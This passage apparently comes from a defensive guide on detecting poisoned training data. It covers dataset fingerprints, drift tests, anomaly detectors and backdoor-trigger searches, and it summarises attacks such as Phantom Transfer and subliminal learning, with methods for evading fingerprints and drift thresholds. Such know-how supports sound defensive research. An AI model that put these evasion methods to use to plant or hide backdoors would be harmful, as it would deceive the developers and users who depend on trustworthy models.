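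Exact search is more promising against the poison that Hu and colleagues used, which teaches an agent to run a script from the attacker's website. The site's address appears in both the agent's command and the poisoned documents. OLMoTrace might miss the match because it ends passages at full stops and would probably split the address at its dots, but an investigator with access to the index can search for the whole address.

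Outsiders without the training data can't use either method. They can only test whether the model seems to have memorized a document, and Akgül and colleagues note that such tests can't reliably show whether a developer used that document.

### How many tags to check by hand

All of this depends on accurate tags. The corpus owner can estimate the error rate by checking a random sample. For each sampled tag, a reviewer compares the raw page with its hash, reruns the extraction and looks up the licence at the source.

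If a share *p* of all tags is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in *n* random tags is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The owner picks *n* so that this chance is at most 5 per cent. If she then finds no errors, she can say with 95 per cent confidence that the error rate is below *p*.

| Error rate to rule out | Tags to check, with no errors found | Time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
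| 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

The size of the corpus hardly affects these numbers, so 299 tags are as informative about a billion documents as about a million. But even an error rate of 0.1 per cent would mean a million wrong tags in the example corpus.

In practice, the checkers will find some errors. For a sample of 1,000 tags, the upper limit on the error rate at 95 per cent confidence is 0.3 per cent with no errors, 0.63 per cent with two, 1.05 per cent with five and 1.7 per cent with ten. Some tags will be impossible to check, perhaps because the page has gone and nobody kept a copy. If 30 tags cannot be checked and the rest have no errors, the limit is about 4 per cent when the 30 count as errors and about 0.3 per cent when they are left out. The owner should report both limits, because leaving out the 30 makes the result look more than ten times better.

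Errors tend to cluster, because one faulty program or careless supplier affects many documents. A sample of 1,000 would contain only about ten documents from a supplier that provided 1 per cent of the corpus, so it is better to take 299 from each supplier, each type of source and each major version of the extraction program. Eight such groups would require checking 2,392 tags, which is about 200 hours of work. After Ana has signed the tags, somebody outside the team that maintains them should draw the sample, so that nobody can correct the chosen tags in advance.

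This method measures ordinary mistakes. If an attacker has given false tags to 250 poisoned documents, a random sample of 2,995 has about one chance in 1,300 of including any of them. To look for forged tags, staff should choose the documents deliberately, starting with those whose tags mark them as most trustworthy.

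## Fingerprinting a dataset to see whether its contents have shifted

Suppose the owner of the example corpus accepts a new edition in June and wants to compare it with the January edition. Cryptographic hashes show whether two files are identical, but not how similar two datasets are. To measure similarity, she needs a dataset fingerprint.

Researchers also use "dataset fingerprinting" to mean looking for evidence, usually by querying a model, that the model's developer trained it on a particular dataset, as in the survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026). An owner comparing two editions of her own corpus doesn't need a model.

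### Estimating overlap with MinHash

The Jaccard similarity, *J*, of two datasets is the number of documents in both divided by the number in at least one. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. MinHash estimates *J* from a few kilobytes per set. Broder introduced the method in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997) to find near-identical web pages. He treated each page as a set of short runs of words, as deduplication programs still do. When MinHash is used to compare datasets, the items in each set are whole documents.

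Suppose the January dataset has documents P, Q, R, S and T, and by June someone has replaced P with U. Four documents are in both sets and six in at least one, so *J* is 4/6, or 0.67. MinHash estimates this as follows:

1. Hash every document with *k* different hash functions. Here *k* is 4, and the hashes are numbers from 0 to 10.
2. For each function, keep only the smallest hash in each dataset. These minima are the fingerprint.
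3. Count how many of the *k* minima agree, and divide by *k*.

| Document | Hash 1 | Hash 2 | Hash 3 | Hash 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P (January only) | 4 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| Q | 7 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| R | 10 | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| S | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| T | 5 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| U (June only) | 8 | 0 | 6 | 8 |
| **January minimum** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **June minimum** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three of the four minima agree, so the estimate is 0.75. The method works because each of the six documents is equally likely to have the smallest hash. The minima agree if that document is one of the four shared ones and differ if it is P or U, so the chance of agreement is 4/6, which is *J*.

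The standard error of the estimate, its typical distance from the true value, is √(*J*(1 − *J*)/*k*). *Accurate Estimators for Improving Minwise Hashing and b-Bit Minwise Hashing* (Li and König, 2011) gives the variance, which is the square of this. In the example, the standard error is 0.24, which is too large to be useful. With 400 functions, it would be 0.024.

*J* can be low even when no documents are missing. If the owner keeps all her documents and adds a billion new ones, *J* falls to 0.5. Li and König extract more information from the same fingerprints by also counting how often each dataset has the smaller minimum. When a small set lies almost entirely inside a much larger one, this can reduce the variance of the estimated overlap by a factor of up to 100. Comparing the minimums also gives the owner a quick test for deletions. If June still has every January document, no June minimum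 can be larger than the corresponding January one, so a single larger minimum means that at least one document is gone.

An owner who has kept the manifests of both editions doesn't need an estimate. She can find every addition and deletion by sorting and comparing the two 32 GB lists of document hashes. MinHash is more useful when a supplier won't share its list, or when she wants to compare dozens of datasets quickly.

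### Datasig, a prototype

In May 2025, the security company Trail of Bits announced Datasig, an open-source tool that applies MinHash to machine-learning datasets. Datasig hashes each data point, such as an image or a text sample, and then computes a fingerprint of 400 hashes. At 8 bytes per hash, a common size, the fingerprint would take up 3.2 KB, however large the dataset.

The company tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits:

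| Datasets compared | True similarity | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Training set and itself | 100% | 100% |
| Training set and half of it | 50% | 52.5% |
| Training set and test set | 0% | 0% |
| Both sets together and the test set | 14.28% | 13% |

The errors are about what the formula predicts. The "bounded error margin as small as 5%" in the announcement is not a strict bound. When the true similarity is 50 per cent, the standard error is 2.5 points, so roughly one estimate in 20 will be off by more than 5 points.

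Datasig is still at an early stage. Trail of Bits' *Dataset fingerprinting*, the package page for version 0.0.7 from February 2026, calls it a "proof-of-concept" and warns of frequent changes. It describes the benchmarking module as "currently broken", and the script for measuring speed supports only MNIST. Trail of Bits' *Dataset fingerprinting library*, the page for the first release, did not include the warning about the benchmarks. There seems to be no published test on close to a billion documents.

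Speed could be a problem at that scale. With 400 functions, the example corpus needs 400 billion hash computations, or about 22 hours on one processor core at 5 million per second. Broder also described a version that uses one function and keeps its smallest values, which would cut the time to a few minutes. Trail of Bits listed such versions among its plans. The program doesn't have to read the 5 TB again if the provenance tags already contain a hash of each text. It should use those hashes rather than the leaves of Ana's Merkle tree, because a leaf that covers the tag changes whenever the collection time changes.

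### Too small a change to see

In its announcement, Trail of Bits suggests that fingerprints can help detect models trained on compromised data. That may work if the whole dataset is known to be bad and its fingerprint is available for comparison, but it won't work for a few poisoned documents in a large corpus.

If an attacker adds 250 documents to the example corpus, *J* falls from 1 to 0.99999975. The chance that all 400 minima stay the same is 0.99999975⁴⁰⁰, or about 99.99 per cent.

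| Change to the example corpus | Minima that differ, on average | Chance of an identical fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Add 250 documents | 0.0001 | 99.99% |
| Add 2,500 documents | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| Add 1 million documents | 0.4 | 67% |
| Replace 50 million documents (5%) | 38 | Practically zero |

Replacing 5 per cent of the corpus is obvious because it lowers *J* to 0.905. The 50 million documents removed and the 50 million added both count as differences.

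The owner would need about 2.8 million hash functions to have a 50% chance of noticing 250 added documents. Even then she would learn only that something had changed, and she could see that more easily from the document count in Ana's signed statement.

Fingerprints are much more sensitive on small datasets. In the traffic recordings that Dahme poisoned, 48 of about 9,600 clips had a changed label. A 400-hash fingerprint has a 98 per cent chance of changing if the program hashes each clip together with its label, but stays the same if it hashes only the sound. An owner should therefore check whether a tool includes the label in each data point before relying on it for labelled data.

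An attacker who knows the hash functions and the January fingerprint can also change the dataset without changing its fingerprint. Adding 50 million documents would normally change about 19 of the minima, but he can identify the documents responsible in advance and add a space to each, which gives it new hashes. He can also delete documents unnoticed if he keeps the 400 or fewer that set the minima. The owner can prevent this by using hash functions that depend on a secret key. Datasig's current algorithm is called `KeyedShaMinHash`, but the example on its package page doesn't supply a secret key.

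### Comparing distributions

MinHash is a poor way to compare two crawls, because most of the documents differ even when nothing is wrong. Common Crawl publishes the Jaccard similarity between its monthly archives. On a page covering crawls up to November 2024, it describes the overlaps in content as small, about the size of the 1 per cent error in its estimates.

A distribution fingerprint, which records general properties of the documents, is more suitable. For the example corpus, it could contain:

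- the share of documents in each band of length
- the share in each language, and from each website or supplier
- the frequency of each label, if the data has labels
- the average embedding. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers.

Common Crawl already publishes some statistics on its archives, covering languages, file types, character sets and top-level domains such as .org or .pt. The NSA and its partners recommend "meaningful statistical methods" for comparing the distributions of training and test data, but they don't name any.

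A standard choice is a two-sample test, which, as *MAGDiff* (2023) explains, uses a random sample from each dataset to check whether the two come from the same distribution. For a single number such as document length, the owner can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each possible length, this test compares the share of each sample at or below that length, then finds the largest gap between the two shares.

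Suppose she draws 10,000 documents from each edition. The table lists a few of the lengths, including the one with the largest gap.

| Length up to | January | June | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 KB | 22.0% | 22.4% | 0.4 points |
| 2 KB | 41.0% | 42.1% | 1.1 points |
| 5 KB | 70.0% | 73.1% | 3.1 points |
| 10 KB | 88.0% | 89.6% | 1.6 points |
| 20 KB | 96.0% | 96.5% | 0.5 points |

For two samples of *n* documents each, chance alone produces a gap larger than 1.36 × √(2/*n*) about 5 per cent of the time. With 10,000 documents in each sample, that is 1.9 points. The gap of 3.1 points is well above this, so the June documents really are shorter, though the test doesn't show why.

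Embeddings are harder to test because they consist of hundreds of numbers. *Failing Loudly* (2018) describes running a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on each number separately or comparing all of them at once with a maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test. *MAGDiff* notes that comparing them all at once doesn't necessarily work better. Comparing only the average embeddings takes less computation, but changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

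None of these tests would detect 250 poisoned documents either, because the threshold in the example is more than 70,000 times their share of the corpus.

### Setting the alarm threshold

An owner who tests 50 properties at the 5 per cent level should expect two or three false alarms for every new edition. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests. *Failing Loudly* uses it because it requires no assumptions about how the tests depend on each other, although this makes it conservative. With 50 tests, the level for each is 0.1 per cent, which raises the threshold for document length from 1.9 to 2.8 points, so the gap of 3.1 points still triggers the alarm.

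*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) also uses permutation testing, which works with any measure of distance. The program mixes the two samples, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives a distance at least as large as the one between the original samples. The study used 100 random splits, which is too few for a significance level of 0.1 per cent. That level needs about 1,000.

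These corrections only deal with chance differences between samples. Two editions of a web corpus always differ a little in reality too, and a large enough sample will reveal it. If the owner compared all billion documents in each edition, a gap of 0.006 points would be statistically significant, and nearly every new edition would raise an alarm. A better threshold also takes into account how much the corpus normally changes:

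1. Compute the gap for each property between consecutive past editions, preferably at least a dozen pairs.
2. Set the threshold above the largest of these gaps, with some margin. Without a margin, an ordinary edition has about a 1 in 13 chance of exceeding the largest of 12 past gaps, so 50 properties would cause about four false alarms each time.
3. Test the threshold on a copy of the corpus by making a change that should raise an alarm, such as replacing 1 per cent of the documents with posts from one forum.
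4. Record the threshold before the next edition arrives, so that nobody can raise it to let that edition through.

If the test in step 3 fails, separate fingerprints for each source may help. New posts from one forum could double the number of documents from that forum while barely affecting the whole corpus. The owner should sign the fingerprints along with the corpus, or an intruder could replace the fingerprints.

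### Gradual drift and sudden attacks

According to NSA and its partners, gradual changes in data are "more likely" to be drift, which happens naturally over time, while abrupt and dramatic changes are more likely to be poisoning. They wrote this mainly about the inputs and accuracy of AI systems in operation, so applying it to a training corpus would extend it beyond its main purpose.

Most abrupt changes to a dataset probably have harmless causes, since most owners change their software and suppliers far more often than they are attacked. The agencies' own list of causes of drift includes a data supplier switching from miles to kilometres, which would multiply every distance by 1.6 overnight. A merger or a new supplier can change a dataset just as suddenly.

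An attacker can also stay below the threshold by making changes gradually. If an insider replaces a random 1 per cent of the documents in the example corpus every month, each edition has a similarity of 0.98 with the one before, which may look like routine maintenance. After a year, the similarity with the original edition is only 0.80. Broder made the same observation about drafts of a paper, where consecutive versions are roughly the same but version 100 is probably far from version 1.

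The owner should therefore compare each edition with a fixed older one as well as with the previous one. This reveals a slow change but not its cause, since a year of legitimate updates could have the same effect. The speed of a small attack hardly matters, because the fingerprint will almost certainly stay the same whether an attacker who needs only 250 documents adds them all in one night or 21 a month.

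The rule still helps staff decide what to investigate first, because they can compare the date of an abrupt change with their records. It is not a good reason to dismiss a gradual change.

### When a legitimate change raises an alarm

Small technical changes can greatly alter a MinHash fingerprint. If a new version of the extraction program adds a blank line after each heading, the hash of every document with a heading changes, although a reader would hardly notice. Broder avoided this by first converting documents to a standard form, without formatting, punctuation or capital letters. This works well for news articles but not for computer code, where an attacker could change what a program does by altering its punctuation.

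Using both kinds of fingerprint together helps to narrow down the cause:

| Document overlap with the last edition | Lengths, languages and sources | What to check first |
|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Almost unchanged | A new extraction program, or a new crawl of the same sites |
| Near zero | Very different | A different set of sites, or delivery of the wrong dataset |
| About half | Almost unchanged | Whether staff doubled or halved the corpus |
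| High | One source has grown sharply | A new supplier, a changed filter, or someone flooding that source |

To check whether software caused a change, staff can run the old and new versions on the same 10,000 raw pages and compare the fingerprints of the results. If these differ by as much as the two editions' fingerprints do, the software is probably responsible. If they hardly differ, the raw pages have changed, and staff can use the provenance tags to see which sources account for the change.

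Explaining an alarm doesn't show that the rest of the data is unaltered. An insider who knows when a new extraction program is due could alter the data at the same time, when everyone expects the fingerprint to change.

### What a shared fingerprint can reveal

Trail of Bits presents datasig as a way to compare datasets without access to the raw data, but a MinHash fingerprint can reveal some of the documents in a dataset. The fingerprint consists of hashes of real documents, so anyone who knows the hash functions can hash a document and check whether the result is one of the minima. If it is, the dataset almost certainly contains that document.

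For the example corpus, this exposes at most 400 documents out of a billion. The risk is much greater for a small private dataset. With 1,000 customers' conversations and 400 functions, each conversation has about a 33 per cent chance of setting at least one minimum. As with the leaf hashes of deleted records, guessing is practical mainly for short, predictable texts.

*Cardinality Estimators do not Preserve Privacy* (2018) reports a similar problem with HyperLogLog, the method Common Crawl uses to estimate how many distinct items its archives contain. Summaries of this kind can be merged without counting anyone twice, so they have to retain information about who is already in them. The paper concludes that they are "almost as sensitive as raw data". This hardly matters for Common Crawl, whose pages are public, but a hospital that shares such a summary of its patients should treat it as confidential.

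A secret key for the hash functions stops outsiders from testing guesses, but not the partner who needs the key to make the comparison. *PrivMin* (2017) and *Differentially Private Sketches for Jaccard Similarity Estimation* (2020) therefore add random noise, which limits what anyone can learn about a single item. The second paper reports precise estimates unless the sets have too few elements, so small private datasets, which need the protection most, may get the least accurate comparisons.

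Averages can also reveal individual records if the owner publishes them for every edition. Suppose 1,000 records have an average length of 5,000 bytes, and adding one more raises the average to 5,002. The new record must be 1,001 × 5,002 − 1,000 × 5,000 = 7,002 bytes long. The same calculation on average embeddings gives the new record's embedding, which may reveal its topic. This is much harder if the owner rounds the averages and publishes them only after adding many records at once.

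## Searching a corpus for poisoned records with anomaly detection

Adding 250 poisoned documents to the example corpus almost never changes its fingerprint, so the owner has to score every document individually to find them. NSA and its partners recommend doing this before training, with algorithms that recognise "statistically deviant patterns" in the data. This works only if the poisoned documents differ from the rest in a way the algorithm measures.

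### What each detector assumes about poison

| Detector | What it looks for | Poison it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | Text that a language model finds hard to predict | Fluent prose |
| Rare-token filter | Words or symbols far more common than in a reference collection | Triggers made of ordinary words |
| Embedding distance | Documents whose meaning is far from that of the others | Text on a common subject |
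| Activation clustering | Records that a trained model processes differently from others with the same label | Records that closely resemble the rest of their label |
| Spectral signature | Records far out along the direction in which the model's representations vary most | The same, and poison that makes up a tiny share of the data |

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that a language model gave each token, based on the tokens before it. If that mean is 5 per cent for a news article, the article's perplexity is 20. Random tokens can raise perplexity into the thousands, so a perplexity filter should find most of the gibberish documents that Souly and colleagues used.

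Poison can also be easier to predict than clean text. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) tests filters on poison hidden in training data that is supposed to improve benchmark scores. The table gives each filter's AUROC, the chance that it rates a random poisoned example as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Task | Median perplexity, clean | Median perplexity, poisoned | AUROC, high perplexity | AUROC, high loss |
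|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 24.65 | 20.70 | 0.414 | 0.029 |
| TweetEval (sentiment of tweets) | 233.11 | 59.01 | 0.098 | 0.000 |
| FalseReject (needless refusals) | 92.39 | 34.76 | 0.084 | 0.000 |

The high-loss filter looks for examples whose answers a model still predicts badly after training on the data. An AUROC near zero means the filter ranked almost every poisoned example as less suspicious than the clean ones, so a filter for unusually low loss would have separated the two groups almost perfectly. But a defender doesn't know in advance whether poisoned examples will have high or low loss, and many of the lowest-loss records in a web corpus are licence texts and cookie notices.

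Mohanty, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *TriShieldRAG*, describe a similar weakness when a model looks up documents to answer a question rather than training on them. They cite an earlier study, PoisonedRAG, in which a language model wrote the false passages and perplexity had AUROCs of 0.25 and 0.12 for detecting them. In their own test, perplexity and duplicate filters together lowered the attack's success rate only from 79 to 77 per cent.

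Rare-token filters work well in small datasets, where a strange trigger word may be the only one of its kind, but in a billion web documents, many usernames, product codes and misspellings occur about 250 times. Embedding distance has a similar problem. An advertisement for a download would stand out in a collection of medical articles, but a web crawl contains thousands like it.

Activation clustering and spectral signatures both date from 2018, when researchers mainly studied image classifiers. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a record. Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to pictures of trucks and labels them "car". With activation clustering, a program trains a model on the data and sorts the activations of all the pictures labelled "car" into two groups. The mislabelled trucks may end up in the smaller group.

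### Spectral signatures step by step

*Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), by Tran, Li and Madry, uses the same kind of internal numbers. Because the trigger alone is enough to predict the label, training strengthens the model's response to it, and this can push the poisoned records away from the others. The method has six steps:

1. Train a model on the whole dataset, including any poison.
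2. For each of the *n* records with a given label, take the representation R(xᵢ), a list of numbers from one of the model's later layers.
3. Compute the mean representation, R̂ = (1/n) Σ R(xᵢ).
4. Put the differences R(xᵢ) − R̂ into a matrix with one row per record. Use singular value decomposition to find *v*, the direction of length 1 along which the rows vary most.
5. Give each record the score τᵢ = ((R(xᵢ) − R̂) · v)².
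6. Remove the records with the highest scores, repeat for the other labels, and train a new model on what remains.

Suppose five records have the representations (3, 2), (3, 0), (4, 1), (2, 1) and (13, 1). Their mean is (5, 1), and they vary most in the first number, so *v* is (1, 0). The scores are 4, 4, 1, 9 and 64, so the fifth record is the most suspicious.

The method needs the averages of the poisoned and clean groups to be far apart compared with the spread within each group. Without that gap, it can miss every poisoned record, as *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) shows. The defenders knew which category contained the 100 poisoned images and flagged 135 images in it, but for most of the tested pairs of categories they found none of the poisoned ones. Picking 135 images at random would have found about 15 poisoned images.

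The method also works only if the poison is a noticeable share of the data. If a share ε of the records lies at a distance Δ from the rest, it adds about εΔ² to the variance in that direction. To match an ordinary variance of σ², Δ has to be σ/√ε. At 5 per cent poison, that is about 4.5 standard deviations, which is plausible. For 250 documents in a billion, it is 2,000 standard deviations, so the direction of greatest variation will almost certainly reflect something harmless, such as the difference between prose and computer code. Web text also has no labels to group it by.

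Researchers still use the method on smaller, labelled datasets. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) applies it to models of program code, where every attack configuration could reach a 100 per cent success rate with only 1 per cent of the data poisoned.

### A million false alarms

Suppose a detector catches 99 per cent of poisoned documents and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of clean ones. If the example corpus contains 250 poisoned documents, the detector flags about 248 of them along with 1 million clean ones, so only about one in 4,000 flagged documents is poisoned.

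| Clean documents wrongly flagged | False alarms | Flagged documents for each poisoned one |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 million | 202,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 million | 4,000 |
| 0.001% | 10,000 | 41 |
| 0.000025% | 250 | 2 |

*Data Security in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, calls exhaustive manual inspection infeasible for pretraining data. At this scale, inspecting only the flagged documents is also impractical. A reviewer who spends one minute on each of the million flagged documents needs about 16,700 hours, or nine working years. She reads for an average of 67 hours between one poisoned document and the next, and each may be hard to recognise because it can look like an ordinary note about a software fix.

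The same detector would work very well on a small fine-tuning set. With 100 poisoned and 4,900 clean examples, it would flag 99 poisoned and about five clean ones, and a person could check all the flagged examples in under two hours.

Running a second detector on the flagged documents helps if its errors are independent of the first detector's. With the same error rates, it would leave about 245 poisoned documents and 1,000 clean ones, which would take about 21 hours to read. In practice the errors overlap, because most detectors flag clean documents that are unusual, such as a page of Icelandic genealogy.

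Searching in two stages saves computing time. A language model with 8 billion parameters would take more than six years on one GPU to judge all 1.25 trillion tokens in the corpus, assuming 100 trillion useful operations per second. Judging only the 0.1 per cent flagged in the first stage would take a little over two days.

### Deleting everything the detector flags

The owner can also skip the review and delete all the flagged documents. This removes 5 GB of the 5 TB, which would hardly affect a large model if the documents were a random selection. With this approach, recall (the share of the poison that the detector catches) matters more than precision (the share of flagged documents that are poisoned).

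Recall determines how much more work the attacker has to do. If 250 documents must survive the search, he has to place 500 when recall is 50 per cent, 2,500 at 90 per cent and 25,000 at 99 per cent. A program can easily place twice as many documents, but at the success rate Graf and colleagues estimated for comments, placing 25,000 would take about 630,000 attempts, which moderators are much more likely to notice.

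But the filter will delete some kinds of documents more often than others. Suppose the corpus has 200,000 documents in Icelandic, and a filter tuned on English wrongly flags 40 per cent of them. Those 80,000 false alarms are 0.008 per cent of the corpus, so the overall false-alarm rate still looks good, but the model loses two fifths of its Icelandic training data. Pages on rare diseases, dialect poetry and computer security are at similar risk, and the security pages may even quote real attacks.

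The owner should set the threshold separately for each language and type of source, and report the share of records removed from each group. If she caps removals at, say, 1 per cent of each group, more poisoned records may survive in groups where the detector works badly, so she should rely more on provenance there. Hu and colleagues mention giving less weight to anonymous web text, which is less drastic than deleting it.

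Attackers can also exploit automatic deletion. Someone who wants a newspaper's articles removed from training data could post suspicious strings in its comment section. If the provenance tags record which part of a page each passage came from, the corpus owner can delete the comments and keep the articles.

### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

A poisoned record may contain nothing suspicious. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seems unrelated to it. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a "teacher" model receives the instruction "You are obsessed with cats" and then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A "student" model that trains on these numbers sometimes starts to name cats as its favourite animal, although cats never appear in the data.

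The effect usually does not occur when teacher and student are different models. It almost disappeared when researchers trained a Qwen model on GPT-4o's output. One hypothesis is that the two models must start from the same parameters because the hidden signal depends on shared associations. If so, an attacker would need to know which model the victim plans to fine-tune. The 2026 paper's title also attributes the effect to LoRA fine-tuning, which trains only added parameters. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in models they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI does not disclose how that service trains models.

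Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, presented an attack in February that works across different models. They built the poisoned data as follows:

1. They took the prompts from Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 examples for teaching models to follow instructions.
2. They had a teacher model, Gemma-3 or GPT-4.1, answer the prompts briefly while under a hidden instruction to favour Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom.
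3. They deleted every answer that matched one of about 100 patterns for the target, such as "Parliament" or "sterling" for the United Kingdom.
4. They had another model rate the remaining answers three times and deleted any in which it saw the slightest favour towards the target.

The surviving answers look harmless. For example, the teacher answered "A software intermediary" when asked what an API is. But students trained on such answers often named the target when asked for their favourite president, country and so on, whereas students trained on clean data almost never did.

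The team then tested 11 defences, including a control that removed a random 10 per cent of the data. The table shows how often GPT-4.1 mini named the target after training on Gemma-3's answers with some of these defences in place.

| Defence | Catholicism | Reagan | Stalin | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random removal of 10% (control) | 66% | 78% | 59% | 36% |
| Word frequencies compared with a clean version | 68% | 84% | 57% | 34% |
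| Language-model judge that knows the attack and target | 46% | 68% | 55% | 32% |
| Another model paraphrases every answer | 32% | 24% | 22% | 52% |
| Activation clustering | 56% | 64% | 49% | 30% |
| Spectral signatures | 72% | 78% | 65% | 36% |
| Classifier trained on samples of the poison | 34% | 56% | 0% | 36% |

The word-frequency filters and language-model judges flagged at most 5.8 per cent of the poisoned answers. Versions of them flagged 3.6 and 7.8 per cent of clean answers, so they did no better than chance. Both caught every record in a conventional backdoor dataset with the trigger word "BadMagick", so they can detect some kinds of poisoning.

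Paraphrasing cut the rate by more than half for three of the four targets in GPT-4.1 mini, so Draganov and colleagues understate its effect when they call it marginal. It helped less with the full-size GPT-4.1 and seems not to have helped at all when the target was the United Kingdom.

The attack also needs far more access than planting a few web pages does. By default, every record in the dataset was poisoned, which may partly explain why methods that look for an unusual minority of records failed. Success depended on the share of poisoned records, unlike with the backdoors of Souly and colleagues. A set with 2,000 poisoned records out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000, both 40% poisoned. The likely attacker is therefore a supplier or contractor who provides much of a fine-tuning set.

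However, when the team combined 25,000 poisoned records with 25,000 clean ones to make models favour Catholicism when a prompt mentioned Reagan, neither the informed judge nor paraphrasing removed the backdoor. An owner who buys synthetic fine-tuning data should ask which model generated it and under what instructions, or generate the answers herself from the supplier's prompts.

### Failures and successes on fine-tuning data

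In *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (September 2026), Furukawa and Oprea tested detectors on a dataset in which a small share of the records was poisoned. In their attack, a contributor to a fine-tuning set tries to steal other users' contributions by submitting maths questions as answers to prompts that begin "Please provide a question about" and name a topic, such as linear algebra. This teaches the model to recite questions on request, including other users' questions. With 100 poisoned records added to 5,040 benign ones, a 14-billion-parameter model reproduced 8.44 per cent of the other users' questions almost word for word, compared with 2.38 per cent without the poisoned records.

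Three text anomaly detectors were each run on the prompts, the responses and both together, and set to flag 2 per cent of the data. Five of these nine configurations found no poisoned records. The best, a detector called CVDD applied to the responses, found 39 per cent of the poisoned records, and 37 per cent of the records it flagged were poisoned. A language-model judge found 4 per cent of the poisoned records, and 1.7 per cent of the records it flagged were poisoned, about the same as the share of poisoned records in the data.

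Simply counting repeated prompts might have worked better than the detectors. Furukawa and Oprea removed duplicate texts before running them. One detector then found 40 per cent of the poisoned prompts with a precision of 2 per cent, which implies that only about five of the 100 poisoned prompts remained. Each would have occurred about 20 times before the duplicates were removed. An attacker who knew about such a count could reword his prompts to avoid it, but this would take extra work.

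*GradSentry* (2026) reports a more successful method. It computes each record's gradient, the set of changes to the model's parameters that training on that record would cause. It then computes the gradient's singular values, which measure how strongly it points in different directions, and scales them into shares pᵢ that add up to 1. The record's score is the entropy of these shares, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. Shares of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 give an entropy of 0.17, while four equal shares give 1.39. Poisoned records had higher entropy than clean ones, and removing them preserved the model's performance on ordinary tasks. According to the paper, this held across several datasets, types of attack and proportions of poisoned records, including when there was little data.

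Because *GradSentry* scores each gradient separately, it avoids the pairwise comparisons that some older methods need. But so far it has been a method for fine-tuning, and its paper leaves pretraining to further research. Computing a gradient takes about three times as much computation as having the model read the text. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the example corpus would occupy 1,000 GPUs for about a week under the same assumptions as before, which a large developer could afford. Choosing the threshold is harder, because the program derives it from the distribution of scores, and 250 documents among a billion would barely change that distribution.

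Language-model judges can also detect poisoned records when given details of the attack. Draganov and colleagues reconstructed two older attacks that hide information in the wording of harmless answers, and gave a judge the codebook. For each attack, the judge removed all 1,035 encoded examples and kept all 1,035 ordinary ones. Scanning for known attacks is therefore worthwhile, though a clean result is little evidence that new ones are absent.

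### Testing the finished model

Some poisoned records will get past these searches, so the owner should also test the trained model. Souly and colleagues point out that ordinary evaluations can miss a backdoor because the model misbehaves only when the trigger is present. The tester has to find the trigger or some other sign of tampering.

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to test methods of finding a backdoor's trigger. They assumed that the tester has the model's parameters and knows which behaviour to look for, such as answering dangerous questions, but has no training data. The most effective method, also the simplest, inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens into some 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often they caused the behaviour. It ranked the real trigger first in 14 of 28 combinations of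 model and attack, and in the top three in 17. Methods that construct a trigger by optimisation never found the real trigger.

The test was easier than a real search because the team had added the trigger to the list of candidates. Trying 24,000 tokens takes 3.6 million prompts, and trying every pair would take 86 billion. An owner who still has the corpus can shorten the list by starting with strings that are common in one group of documents and rare elsewhere.

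A token that causes the behaviour isn't necessarily a planted trigger. In one model, 97 per cent of random tokens changed the answer. Filtering tokens by how strongly they suppress the link between the model's parameters and its normal behaviour removed most of these false triggers. Some backdoors have no trigger word, such as one that made models speak badly of a particular person whenever he came up.

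Hughes and colleagues also found that scores on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, shifted by up to 10 per cent in some backdoored models, while other scores hardly changed. But most of their fine-tuning sets were 10 per cent poison, so a much weaker attack on pretraining data may not cause such a shift.

Asking a model direct questions takes little effort and sometimes reveals poisoning. When Draganov and colleagues asked their pro-Reagan models questions such as "What's your favourite thing?", a judge noticed something odd in every evaluation, compared with 30 per cent of evaluations of a clean model. The method did much worse on models that showed their bias only after a trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes another approach for testers who can't see the parameters. They start with "How are you?" and feed each answer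 back to the model as the next prompt, hoping that the answers drift towards the training data and eventually include the trigger. This could take a very long time if the trigger occurs in only 250 of a billion documents.

### Measuring a detector with planted records

The owner can measure recall on her own data by planting test records:

1. Someone outside the detection team writes 300 documents that imitate one kind of attack, such as technical notes that tell an agent to run a script. The web addresses in them lead nowhere.
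2. That person mixes them into a copy of the raw data, before text extraction and filtering, and keeps a secret list of them.
3. The detection team runs its usual software with a threshold that it chose beforehand.
4. The author of the documents counts how many got through, and notes which step removed each of the others. The language filter may deserve the credit instead of the detector.

The calculation is the same as for checking a sample of provenance tags. If the detector catches all 300 documents, the owner can be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate is below about 1 per cent. If it misses three, the upper limit is 2.6 per cent, and if it misses ten, 5.6 per cent.

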